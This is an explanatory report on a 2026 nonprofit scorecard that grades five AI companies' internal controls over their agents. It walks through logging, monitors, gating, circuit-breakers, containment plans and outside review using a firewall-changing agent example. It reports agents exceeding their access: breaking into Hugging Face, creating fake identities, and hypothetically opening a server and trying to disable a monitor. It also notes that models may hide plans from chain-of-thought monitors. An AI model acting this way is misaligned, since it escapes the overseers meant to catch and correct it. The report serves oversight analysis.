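# The August 2026 Study of Whether AI Companies Can Control Their Own Systems

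## What is the study, and who produced it?

In August 2026, Deepa Seetharaman reported for Reuters that a study had found serious gaps in how five AI companies monitor and oversee their systems. The study that fits this description is the first assessment by Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that two former OpenAI employees had launched three months earlier. Guidelight graded Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on six practices, including monitoring what AI systems do inside the company and planning how to shut one down. It scored the companies from 0 to 5, using public evidence up to 18 August 2026.

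All five are frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, xAI makes Grok, and Meta, which owns Facebook, makes its own assistant. Most people know these companies through their chatbots. Guidelight asked what the companies' AI systems do when the companies use them internally, where customers never see them, and who or what monitors that work.

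In 2023, the chief executives of two of the five companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each told a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to preventing AI from one day escaping human control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company aimed to develop and publish techniques that make AI systems "safer and more controllable". It is hard for an outsider to check whether a company has kept a promise that general. Guidelight broke part of it into practices specific enough that a reader can look for evidence of each one.

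The link between Reuters' story and Guidelight's assessment is inferred from the date, the number of companies and the subject. The other candidates from that summer fit badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is probably the better-known scorecard, but it came out in July, covers nine companies (including DeepSeek and Mistral) and deals with subjects from current harms to corporate governance. Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) appeared on 5 August and concerned a British government body's tests of models from two companies. Seetharaman also wrote a Reuters story dated 18 August, the last day of Guidelight's evidence, but it was about OpenAI's decision to slow down its model development. If the match is wrong, Reuters was describing someone else's work, but Guidelight's scores would be unaffected.

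### Guidelight and its founders

Page Hedley and Steven Adler launched Guidelight AI Standards on 19 May 2026. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Adler had worked there on product safety. The organisation writes standards that describe what a careful AI company ought to do, in enough detail that someone can check whether a given company does it. Its first standards dealt with control (a term explained below) and transparency.

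Guidelight both writes standards and grades companies, so it has an interest in people taking its standards seriously. This is a mild conflict of interest, and many respectable organisations have the same one, but it affects how to read the results. The grades measure companies against Guidelight's idea of good practice. Someone who thinks different practices matter more could accept every score and still disagree about which company is the safest.

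Guidelight's stated rule is to take no money from AI companies or the people who work for them. The rule guards against the kind of conflict of interest that arose before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the credit-rating agencies that graded their bonds, and the agencies gave top marks to many bonds that later failed. Guidelight can't lose a client by giving a low score, because the companies it grades aren't clients. The rule does less about the subtler pressure to please donors, who probably already think that AI companies need scrutiny and might be disappointed by a study that found everything in good order.

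Adler, a former OpenAI employee, also still holds equity in the company, which gives him a financial reason to go easy on it or to be hard on its four competitors. But both founders have publicly criticised OpenAI. In 2025 Hedley helped to organise an open letter against its plan to restructure its business, and Adler criticised its approach to safety in an essay in The New York Times. Adler therefore has reasons to favour OpenAI and reasons to be hard on it, and there is no sensible way to work out their net effect.

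xAI raises a separate question. The founders wrote a report on that company for investors in SpaceX, the rocket company that owns it. Writing for a company's investors is different from taking the company's money, so the report doesn't seem to break the funding rule. It does mean that the founders have passed judgement on xAI in more than one place and for more than one audience. A reader who meets a low score for xAI could fairly ask whether one judgement coloured the other.

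The founders' interests don show that any particular score is wrong. They are a reason to check the scores, which anyone can do because Guidelight relied on public evidence. Bias could most easily affect scores in the middle of the scale, where a grader has to decide whether a company's vague sentence about its monitoring amounts to "limited" implementation (a 2) or "substantial" implementation (a 3). It could do much less to the score of a company that has published nothing. So the founders' interests matter more for a one-point difference between two companies than for the broad finding that there are gaps.

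### Agents, internal deployment and monitors

Understanding the study requires a few terms, the first of which is *agent*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents as models connected to tools and designed to act on their own across many steps. The tools might be a code editor, a web browser or a company's internal systems. If someone wants to fly to Lisbon, a chatbot replies with a list of flights, while an agent opens the browser, compares the fares, types in the passenger's name and pays. The traveller can notice and ignore a wrong date in the chatbot's list, but an agent that makes the same mistake has already bought the ticket. All of the study's questions arise because an agent can do damage before anyone has read its output.

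*Internal deployment* is a company's use of its own AI systems for its own work, including systems it hasn't released. For example, an unreleased model may write code for the next model or run experiments overnight on the company's computers. Similarly, a car maker's engineers might drive a prototype to the office before it goes on sale.

A *monitor* is a program that checks an agent's activity for signs of misbehaviour. Banks have used similar software for decades to flag unusual card payments, such as one at a petrol station abroad an hour after one at a supermarket at home. AI companies often use another AI model as the monitor because people are too slow. According to Seetharaman, OpenAI often ran several evaluations of its models at once, at high speed, and they produced so much data that employees struggled to keep up. In August the company said it was adding AI systems to monitor the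 agents it was testing.

Using AI to monitor AI has two weaknesses. 凤凰网's *外媒：AI末日论甚嚣尘上，美科技巨头为何管不住AI？* (2026), a Chinese report that relays coverage by The New York Times, mentions researchers' worry that a monitoring model may side with other AI systems more readily than the humans who set the rules would. The monitor may also miss plans that the agent doesn't write down. A common method is to read the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces while it works out what to do, which can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But as Seetharaman noted, some early research suggests that a model may leave a plan to break the rules out of that reasoning, and OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about how well the method works. A company can therefore have a monitor and still not know what share of rule-breaking it catches.

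### Control and alignment

*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims match what its developers intend. *Control* refers to measures that limit the harm a system can do even if its aims don't match. People outside the field tend to use the two words interchangeably.

A shop that hires a cashier uses both alignment and control. To get an honest cashier, it interviews people, calls their references and trains them well, which is the alignment part. It also counts the till every evening, points a camera at the counter and has the manager keep the key to the safe. Those are controls, and they work or fail regardless of what the cashier is thinking. AI companies are in a somewhat harder position, because shops have centuries of experience with dishonest cashiers and a fair idea of what one can do in an afternoon, and nobody has that kind of experience with a new model.

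A company that fully solved alignment would, in principle, need control much less, but no company has. 凤凰网 presents alignment as the harder half of the problem, because it means getting something like human values into a model so that its decisions serve people's interests. Alignment is also hard to verify from outside, since a model that shares its developer's aims can produce the same output as one that behaves well only while someone is looking. Control is easier to ask about, because a company either has a written plan for shutting down a model that tries to defeat its safeguards or doesn't. That makes control a natural subject for a small nonprofit that works from public documents.

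The case for controlling AI systems doesn't depend on their being hostile. The agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in the incident behind OpenAI's slowdown, was trying to satisfy the goal of a test. Many AI researchers think talk of a threat to humanity is exaggerated and distracts from more practical problems such as cybersecurity and disinformation, and 凤凰网 also reports that there was no evidence, as of September 2026, of lasting damage from an AI system out of its developer's control. But an overeager agent with access to the wrong systems is a cybersecurity problem too, so people who doubt that AI could cause extinction can still want it monitored.

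### Why internal use is a separate question

A public chatbot's good behaviour does not show that the company has its other systems under control. The simplest of several reasons is that a company tests a model and uses it internally before selling it. The protections it adds for a product launch may not exist yet when its own staff start working with the model. Astra, the OpenAI model at the centre of the August slowdown, had no public users at the time.

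The danger inside the company is also different. Safeguards on a public product deal largely with what users might do, such as asking for help with a cyberattack, which the model should refuse. Inside the company, a trusted engineer may give an agent a legitimate task, and the worry is what the agent does while carrying it out. Even a model that refuses every bad request could cause trouble this way. The agent may also be working near things that no customer can reach, such as the company's source code or the systems that train and test its next model.

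OpenAI has acknowledged the internal risk. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, links the risks of developing and testing models internally to the models' growing capability, and commits the company to stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Two outside researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, were blunter that autumn, saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, identifies them as co-authors with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their statement is still the judgement of two people, however well placed, and doesn't specify which company lacks which safeguard. Guidelight tried to provide that detail by grading each company.

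Misbehavior is also much harder for outsiders to detect in a company's internal agents than in its public chatbot. Anyone can open the chatbot and try to make it misbehave, and thousands of people do so for fun. Hardly anyone outside the company can watch its internal agents at work, so the public mostly depends on what the company chooses to publish.

### What kind of evidence the study offers

Guidelight based its assessment on public evidence, so it is not an audit. An auditor would verify a company's claims with deep access to its private information. Guidelight would give a company little credit for an excellent monitor it had never described, and might not detect that a well-described monitor was run badly.

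Guidelight is a private nonprofit, not a regulator. It can't fine companies, order them to change anything or make them hand over documents. A low score in its assessment doesn't mean that a company has broken a law.

Guidelight didn't test any model either. That kind of evidence comes from work like the British tests that Reuters covered on 5 August. The AI Security Institute ran agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol through security evaluations and caught one of them creating fake online identities to get into secure systems. Such tests show what an agent will do in a particular set-up, but not whether the company that built the model would have noticed the same behaviour on its own network, which is closer to what Guidelight wanted to know.

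## What six practices did the study look for?

Guidelight took the six practices from its broader standard on control. Two are for detection: logging what AI systems do inside the company and measuring how well the monitors work. One is for prevention and puts a check before high-risk actions. Two are for emergencies: halting AI activity when warnings surge and having a plan ready for a model that tries to defeat its controls. The sixth is review by outsiders.

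A company could in theory skip all six practices by showing that its models are too weak to do serious harm. miclchen writes in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* that the evaluation organisation METR relied mainly on this kind of argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a "time horizon" of about 2 hours 40 minutes, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours. As models improve, companies have to argue instead that their safeguards would catch or stop a model that may be capable of harm. Guidelight's six practices are roughly what an outsider would want to see before believing that.

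One example can show what each practice does. Suppose an engineer goes home and leaves a coding agent to fix a program that keeps failing its tests. The program fails because a firewall (software that decides which computers can connect to which) blocks it from reaching another server. Around midnight, the agent finds the cause and starts to change the firewall rule. The engineer did ask it to make the tests pass, but the new rule would also open the server to every other program on the network, and nobody on the security team knows about it.

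### Logging internal AI activity

Without a log, the tests could pass, the engineer could be satisfied, and the server could stay open until somebody found it by accident or broke in. A good log would record the time, the agent, the task, and the firewall rule before and after the change. The security team could then reverse the change and look for others like it.

The main question about a log is how much it covers. A company might record everything its staff do with the official coding tool but nothing that researchers do with agents they start from their own scripts. That company could truthfully say "We log internal AI use", but the claim would be misleading. It would be more convincing if the company specified which systems the log covers, what share of AI activity that is, how long it keeps the records and who can alter them.

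The last detail matters because a record is poor evidence if the agent it describes can edit it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) quotes a list of safeguards from OpenAI that included recording every agent action in a database no one can edit and automatically checking the records afterwards for evidence of harm. The institute found no sign at the time that OpenAI had put the list into practice.

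Those automated checks are essential because logging reveals problems only if the logs are scanned. A thousand agents each taking a thousand actions a day would produce a million entries daily, more than any security team would read. Adler was urging AI companies to monitor their internal AI use in the spring of 2025, a year before he co-founded Guidelight.

### Measuring monitor efficacy

Monitor efficacy is the percentage of cases a monitor catches of the misbehaviour it is meant to detect. If agents make 100 improper changes to security settings and the monitor flags 80, its efficacy for that kind of misbehaviour is 80%. Guidelight looked for companies that measure this, because a company that has never done so may be relying on a monitor that misses most of the misbehaviour.

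Nobody knows the true number of improper changes, because the ones the monitor misses go unnoticed. To measure how many it catches, a company has to stage some. It can have people or AI systems make improper firewall changes in a safe copy of its network, mix them in with ordinary work and count how many the monitor flags. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Anthropic as focusing more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

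The size of the test matters a lot. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 staged attempts could still miss almost one attempt in seven, by the usual 95% standard in statistics. Realism matters too, but is harder to quantify. If the staged attempts are cruder than real ones, the monitor will look better than it is.

A company also needs to count false alarms. Suppose 100 of the day's million actions are improper, and the monitor catches 80 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless actions. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of the day's alerts are real. Staff would get about 45 alerts an hour, and at ten minutes each, reviewing them would require seven or eight people on duty at all times. The company could make the monitor less sensitive to reduce this work, but the monitor would then catch fewer improper actions. An efficacy figure means little unless the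 company also gives the false-alarm rate and describes the test that produced both.

In the firewall example, measurement helps in advance rather than at midnight. Weeks earlier, the company finds that its monitor misses half of all firewall changes and fixes it.

### Gating high-risk actions

A monitor that reads the log may flag the firewall change only after the server has been open for five minutes. Gating requires a check to approve a high-risk action before an agent may take it. The agent submits the new firewall rule and waits. An engineer sees that the rule would open the server to the whole network, rejects it and suggests a narrower one.

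Many software companies already do something similar with people by requiring a second engineer to approve a change before it takes effect. OpenAI's 2025 list also included human approval of agent actions, either as the default or when a monitor escalates the case. The check can also be automated, which is faster and avoids lapses caused by boredom, but the company then has to measure how well it works, as it does with a monitor.

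Requiring human approval for every action would defeat the purpose of having agents. If an agent takes 500 actions in a night and a person needs five minutes to approve each one, the approvals take almost 42 hours. A company therefore has to decide which actions are risky enough to justify the wait. Changes to security settings clearly are, but the choice is less obvious for starting a large training run or installing outside software. If a company requires too many approvals, its staff will soon click "approve" without reading.

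The useful evidence here is the list of gated actions, or at least their categories, and who or what approves them. It would also help to know how often the check refuses a request. A 99.9% approval rate might mean that the agents are very well behaved, or that nobody is reviewing the requests.

### Circuit-breaking

A gate checks one action at a time, so it's easy to miss a pattern. Suppose the company moved all its coding agents to a new model that afternoon. Two or three agents try to change a security setting on a normal night, but tonight 40 have tried by one in the morning. The gate has refused all 40 attempts, so they have done no harm yet. But something is clearly wrong with the new model, and the same agents are also taking thousands of actions that no gate covers.

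Circuit-breaking means halting or restricting AI activity after a surge of flagged misbehaviour like this one. Here the company might pause every agent running on the new model and switch back to the old model until morning.

Stock exchanges use fixed thresholds like this. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Traders know these numbers in advance, so nobody has to argue during a crash about whether things are bad enough to stop. An AI company needs fixed thresholds for much the same reason. Pausing every coding agent could lose the whole company a night's work, and the person on duty at one in the morning may hesitate to do that when the cause could be a faulty monitor.

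OpenAI has a related rule for individual alerts rather than surges. Axios reports that when its monitoring system alerts staff that an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, they must pause the activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default because staff have to pause the activity if they are unsure. But an agent can change a firewall rule in less than a second, so a rule like this can't replace a gate. It is better suited to trouble that builds up slowly. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to respond. However, OpenAI is making this claim about its own system and an incident it already knew about, and the next one will be harder to catch.

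To show that it has a working circuit-breaker, a company would need to state the threshold, what stops when the threshold is reached, and who can restart it. A record of drills would strengthen the evidence.

### A containment plan

Circuit-breakers suit problems that may turn out to be innocent and allow a quick restart. A containment plan is a protocol, written in advance, for restricting or shutting down a model that the company has caught trying to defeat its controls. In the example, investigators reading the log the next morning might find that one of the 40 agents tried to turn off the monitor after the gate blocked its request. Restoring normal operation after 15 minutes would then be reckless. The company has to assume that the model could do the same thing wherever it is running, and keep it restricted until someone understands what happened.

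It's much easier to work out the details of a shutdown beforehand. Someone has to have the authority to shut the model down, even when the chief executive is unavailable or reluctant. The company has to know where every copy is running, which passwords and permissions each one holds, and what will stop working. Adler has pointed out that AI companies use their own models to secure the systems those models run on. Switching off a suspect model might therefore disable part of a company's security, and it would be better to discover this in a drill than in an emergency.

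The general idea predates the current worry about agents. *Deployment corrections* (2023) borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins before they happen. It recommended that AI developers keep control over access to their models and set up dedicated teams to respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after deployment. Guidelight's version is narrower, since it concerns a model's attempts to defeat its own controls.

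The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the copy on myctrl.tools, also calls for companies to have ways of deactivating AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. It says people should be assigned responsibility for doing this and should understand that responsibility. Otherwise, a company that has an off switch can still lose time finding out who is allowed to use it.

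A company might reasonably keep some of its containment plan secret, just as a bank doesn't publish the layout of its vault. It could still disclose that the plan exists, what would trigger it, who makes the final decision and when staff last practised it.

### Third-party review

Third-party review means that an outside body examines the controls with some access to non-public information. The practices described so far depend on the company's own word, because the company chooses what to log, designs the tests of its monitor and judges the results.

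A reviewer in the firewall case could ask for that night's log and check whether the alerts reached anyone, how long the response took and whether the company paused the agents when its own rules said it should. The reviewer could also stage a few improper firewall changes without telling the monitoring team when to expect them. This would test the people as well as the software, and a company is unlikely to be very strict when testing itself this way.

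Adler has written about this practice too, as a co-author of Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal policy, goes further and calls for independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. In AI, by contrast, outside researchers typically arrive after something has gone wrong.

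Guidelight's definition is looser than that, since "some access" could mean anything from a permanent desk in the building to a two-hour video call. To get full credit from a sceptical reader, a company would name the reviewer, describe what the reviewer could and couldn't see, and let the reviewer publish the findings, including unflattering ones.

### How the practices depend on each other

The practices work in sequence, so a weakness in one limits the benefit of the others. Suppose a company's log covers 90% of what its agents do, its monitor catches 80% of the misbehaviour in the log, and staff respond before any damage is done in half of the cases the monitor catches. If misbehaviour is spread evenly across the agents' activity, the company prevents damage in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of cases, even though it could truthfully advertise a monitor that catches 80% of logged misbehaviour.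 A perfect monitor would raise the overall figure to 45%, while always responding in time would raise it to 72%. A company that has focused entirely on detection may therefore gain more by responding faster than by improving its monitor.

Gating is partly an exception, because a gate on firewall changes works even if the monitor fails. But the company has to know which actions to gate, which it learns largely from logs of what agents have tried to do. The circuit-breaker needs a reliable count of flags, so a monitor that misses most misbehaviour will also fail to trigger it. Reviewers also can't do much with an empty log.

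Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) describes the principles behind such controls as "analytically distinct but operationally entangled". It maps common proposals for overseeing agents onto an existing framework of AI controls and finds that the framework already includes logging, kill switches and human approval, sometimes under other names. Companies' main difficulty is choosing the right controls for a given agent and getting them to work together.

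### What the six practices leave out

Stanford Law School's list also includes sandboxing, which means running an agent in a sealed-off environment, and rate limits, which cap how much it can do in a given time. Neither is among the six practices Guidelight selected from its wider standard, so a company could do well on all six and still be careless about something else.

The most important omission is probably limits on access. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the permissions the job requires. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarises a framework that applies this principle to AI systems, and advises companies to weigh the benefits of giving a system more permissions against the risks of less human oversight. The coding agent's job was to fix a program. If the company had never given it the ability to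 change firewall rules, its attempt would have failed at once, without a gate or an engineer on the night shift.

The amount of access an agent has largely determines how much protection the other safeguards must provide. Two companies with identical monitors could face very different risks if one of them lets its agents change the firewall. There is still a decent argument for leaving access out of a public scorecard, because publishing exactly what a company's agents can reach would help attackers.

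## How were the companies scored, and what does a low score mean?

Guidelight scored each of the five companies on each of the six practices, for a total of 30 scores. Two staff members scored each company independently from the public evidence, and a third person helped settle their disagreements. Guidelight also invited people at the companies to correct errors or disclose more.

### From documents to scores

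On the scale from 0 to 5, Guidelight counts both a 2 (limited) and a 3 (substantial) as partial implementation, and choosing between them takes judgement. Suppose a company writes that it logs the activity of its internal agents and reviews the logs regularly. One scorer might give it a 2 because the company doesn't specify which agents it logs or how often it reviews the logs. Another might give it a 3 because the company has publicly said that it does both logging and reviewing. Both scores are reasonable. If the two scorers had worked together, they might have settled on the more confident one's first answer, and nobody would have learned that the evidence was ambiguous.

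The final scores don't show how often the two scorers agreed before the third person got involved. Suppose they gave the same score in 24 of the 30 cases, or 80%. If most of the scores were 1s and 2s, two people scoring at random might agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance from chance agreement to perfect agreement the scorers covered. Here it would be (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which is decent but much less impressive than 80% sounds. Readers who knew the real agreement rate could judge whether a one-point difference between two companies is bigger than the usual difference between two scorers.

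High agreement wouldn't prove the scores right, either. Both scorers worked for Guidelight, so they could share a blind spot.

Companies tend to respond to draft scores when given the chance. When Stanford researchers showed ten AI companies a first draft of their transparency ratings, all ten corresponded with them, and eight contested specific scores, arguing that they deserved 8.75 more points on average (Fortune, 2023). This stage helps catch plain mistakes, such as a paragraph that a scorer missed in a long technical report. It also lets companies lobby, and the ones with the most policy staff can lobby hardest. Guidelight limits this problem by relying on public evidence, because an argument should only help a company if it points to something that anyone can read.

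### From scores to letter grades

Guidelight gave the six practices equal weight, so a company's overall score is the average of its six scores. An average of 2.50, or 15 out of 30 points, earned a C+.

The letter grade seems more generous than the number, since half marks on an exam would be an F in most American schools. The two fit together better on the grade-point scale that American colleges use, where a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− is worth 2.7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) used such a scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Guidelight appears to have done the same, judging by how its numbers and letters line up.

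If the inference is right, and each grade starts at its grade-point value, a company with 15 points would keep its C+ after gaining or losing one point. Two more points would raise it to a B−, and two fewer would lower it to a C. Two close calls between "limited" and "substantial" could change a company's grade, so it would be unwise to read much into a small difference in grade between two companies.

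An average also hides differences that the six separate scores would show. A company that scores 3 on three practices and 2 on the other three gets 2.50. So does a company with perfect scores for logging, measuring its monitors and gating high-risk actions, and zeros for circuit-breaking, containment planning and third-party review. The second company would be excellent at noticing that a model was trying to defeat its controls, but would have no plan for what to do next.

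Guidelight gave every practice equal weight. If it had weighted some more heavily, it would have had to defend the weights, and readers could have suspected it of choosing them to favour a particular company.

### The four possible cases

Whether a company has a containment plan and whether it tells the public about one are separate facts, which gives four combinations:

| | The company publicly describes a plan | The company publishes nothing about a plan |
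|---|---|---|
| **It has a plan** | Higher score, deserved | Low score, although the plan exists |
| **It has no plan** | Higher score, undeserved | Low score, deserved |

Guidelight's method measures whether a company has disclosed a safeguard, but not whether the safeguard exists. A low score can therefore mean that a safeguard is missing, that the company has not disclosed it, or some of both, as when a company has a weak plan and has published only part of it. A higher score can rest on a claim that nobody outside the company has verified.

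A company can score higher than it deserves without lying. It might describe a gate that covers only one of its three coding tools, or announce a plan that the responsible team abandons in the next reorganisation. OpenAI published a list of safeguards in 2025, when there was no sign that it was using them. A careful scorer will give less credit for intentions, but only if the wording makes clear that they are intentions.

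The table does not cover a company that openly admits it has no plan. Such a company would presumably get the same low score as one that said nothing, even though it was more honest and gave readers better information.

Other scorecards have the same ambiguity. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. The other four may not have tested for these capabilities, or may have tested without reporting it.

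### How much silence reveals

A low score is still evidence about the safeguard itself. How strong the evidence is depends on how readily companies publish good news.

Suppose 50 of 100 AI companies have a containment plan, and companies without a plan never claim to have one. If 60% of the companies with a plan publish something about it, 30 companies publish something and 70 stay silent. Of the silent companies, 20 (29%) have a plan, so it would be fair to guess that a silent company has none, though the guess would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. But if only 10% of the companies with a plan publish anything about it, 45 of the 95 silent companies (47%) have one. An outsider would then learn almost nothing from a company's silence, because the chance that the company had a plan was 50% to begin with.

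In England, a restaurant can choose whether to display its official hygiene rating, which also runs from 0 to 5. Diners are right to be a little wary when there is no rating in the window, because a restaurant with a 5 has good reason to display it. AI companies have more mixed incentives about disclosure. A detailed account of a monitor could help someone evade it, and a company's lawyers may worry about promises that a court could later quote.

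These worries apply to some practices much more than others. A company might help an attacker by listing the kinds of misbehaviour its monitor tends to miss, but would hardly do so by revealing that an outside body had examined its controls. So silence about third-party review should count against a company more than silence about monitor efficacy, although Guidelight's scale treats them alike.

Guidelight's invitation to disclose more also makes a company's silence slightly stronger evidence that it has no containment plan. A company that expected a low score because it had never mentioned its plan could have published a paragraph about it. If it didn't, it may have had no plan, or it may have decided that improving its score from a three-month-old nonprofit wasn't worth the trouble, which is quite believable for a company of this size.

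### Should only public evidence count?

Guidelight scored the companies on public evidence, so anyone who doubts a score can read the same documents and come up with their own. If it had asked the companies for confidential briefings instead, readers would have had to trust its account of what it heard.

Public evidence is also fairer to companies that Guidelight's founders know less well. The founders would probably hear more from former colleagues at OpenAI than from anyone at xAI, so private information could have skewed the comparison even if it was all true. And if companies can raise their scores only by publishing something, they have a reason to do so, which helps everyone else trying to find out what these companies do.

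A compromise is to use public evidence and add a questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how this worked in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, for which seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies using 37 indicators. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent the companies a survey. Five completed it, so the reviewers had extra information about only those five. The survey would have been of limited use to Guidelight anyway, because it had 16 questions about whistleblowing policies and only three about internal deployments.

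The main objection to relying on public evidence is that it rewards companies for describing safeguards rather than building them. A good writer can improve a company's score in a week, much less time than a team of engineers needs to build a decent monitor. Describing a safeguard also often takes time from the engineers who would otherwise be improving it. Companies will learn what graders look for and write their documents to match, much as universities did once newspapers began to rank them.

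Guidelight's defenders can reply that a false claim is riskier to make in public than in private. Hundreds of employees may know whether the company monitors its agents, and any of them can read a false description and complain to a manager or a journalist. A reassuring remark in a confidential briefing carries much less of that risk. This argument is strong for outright invention but weaker for exaggeration, because few people would risk their jobs over a document that promises "regular" reviews when the reviews happen twice a year.

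Graders can also demand better disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators partly to make sure the information companies disclose is useful. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 in that edition, even though both release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Releasing a model is a large disclosure, but it tells outsiders little about how the company made the model or what the company does to keep people safe.

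Stanford CRFM's approach is easier to defend than Guidelight's because its index is meant to measure only transparency, while Guidelight's labels refer to implementation. Readers who see that a company has "limited" implementation of circuit-breaking will naturally assume its circuit-breaker is weak, when the company may have a good one that it has never described. "Limited public evidence of implementation" would be clumsier but more accurate.

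Third-party review is the best way to find out which companies deserve their scores. A point for it arguably matters more than any other point, because such review makes the other scores more believable.

### Earlier scorecards

Researchers had scored AI companies on public evidence before. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments on AI from a group of companies that eventually grew to 16. A research team later checked how well all 16 had kept these commitments, using public information up to the end of 2024. The team broke eight commitments, on product safety, system security and public trust, into 30 indicators, and gave evidence for each of the 480 resulting scores.

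This design resembles Guidelight's in having a fixed cut-off date and a rubric, but its standard came from promises the companies had made. A company with a low score therefore couldn't easily complain that the researchers had an odd idea of good practice. Guidelight wrote its own standard, so it could ask for more than companies had promised, but they can more easily dismiss the result. The White House team also aimed for criteria concrete enough that a scorer could decide whether a company had met them, which leaves less room for argument than choosing between "limited" and "substantial".

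Other researchers have graded safety frameworks, the documents that set out how companies will manage the risks of their most capable models. Proposals for grading them date back to at least 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gave quotes and reasoning for all 780 scores.

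Grading a framework avoids much of the trouble with hidden safeguards, because researchers are grading the document itself. But a company can fail to keep the commitments in its framework. Guidelight asked what the companies actually do, which is closer to what most people want to know but much harder to establish from documents.

Each of Guidelight's six practices determines about 17% of a company's overall score, while a criterion in the 2025 evaluation of frameworks determines about 1.5% on average. One misjudged score therefore changes a company's overall score far more in Guidelight's study. But a sceptical reader could check all six of Guidelight's scores for a company in an afternoon, and hardly anyone will check the 780 scores in the 2025 evaluation.

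The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre based in Cambridge, scored companies against 42 recommended safety policies and put the results in an open spreadsheet, where readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed. Guidelight weights its scores equally, so readers can do the same by hand. For example, a reader who thinks a company deserved a 3 for logging instead of a 2 can add 0.17 to its average.

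## What did the study find at each company?

Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the best grade, a C+. Google got a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F.

| Company | Points (out of 30) | Average (out of 5) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 2.50 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2.50 | C+ |
| Google | 9 | 1.50 | D+ |
| xAI | 5 | 0.83 | D− |
| Meta | 4 | 0.67 | F |

The 30 scores averaged 1.6, and none was higher than 3. This means Guidelight judged that no company had more than partially implemented any practice.

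Google scored six points below the two leaders and four above xAI. Gaps that large are unlikely to come from a few close scoring decisions. But xAI scored only one point more than Meta, and that point kept xAI from failing as Meta did. If a D− starts at 0.7, as it does on the American grade-point scale, Meta missed it by 0.03. Meta would have tied with xAI if a scorer had read one vague sentence more generously. The Future of Life Institute's summer index ranked the two in the opposite order, giving Meta a D+ and xAI an F, so it would be a mistake to conclude from Guidelight's grades that xAI is safer than Meta.

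### Monitoring is ahead of prevention and containment

Across the five companies, monitoring was more developed than prevention and containment. In the firewall example, a typical company would have a fairly good record of how its agent opened the server to the whole network, but would be less likely to have stopped the agent.

One probable reason is that a company can monitor its agents without slowing them down. A gate makes the agents wait, so researchers who want their results by morning have a reason to argue against every new one. A containment plan is an even bigger commitment, because managers have to agree in advance to switch off what may be the company's most valuable model. Engineers would also want logs even if they had no worries about safety, because the same record that shows an agent changing a firewall rule shows why its program kept failing.

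Some of monitoring's lead may come from what the companies' staff prefer to write about, because Guidelight could only score what the companies had made public. Researchers have more reason to publish tests of monitors, which other researchers will cite, than shutdown procedures, which hardly anyone builds a career on.

The pattern doesn't hold at every company. Anthropic scored as well for gating high-risk actions as it did for logging, and OpenAI got a 3 for containment.

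### Anthropic

Anthropic got 15 points in total, with a 3 for every practice except the containment plan, for which it got a 0.

The 0 is consistent with the 3 for circuit-breaking, even though both practices involve stopping AI systems, because a circuit-breaker only pauses agents until someone finds the cause of the warnings. On the public evidence, Anthropic could probably notice 40 agents trying to change firewall rules, refuse the requests and pause the agents. But it hadn't published who would decide what to do next if one of the agents was found to have tried to disable its monitor, or what rules that person would follow.

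This fits Axios' description of Anthropic as putting more effort into testing whether monitors can spot sabotage than into automatic shutdown. Starting with detection is defensible, because a company can't contain a model it hasn't caught, but stopping at detection is less so.

Anthropic may well have an unpublished plan. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, one company said it had emergency response measures, although it had not publicly disclosed a formal plan.

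Still, Anthropic usually publishes a lot, so its silence is stronger evidence than most companies' would be that the containment plan is missing or unfinished. It got a B+ for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, the highest grade of the nine companies, and it issued a Risk Report on its own models in August 2026.

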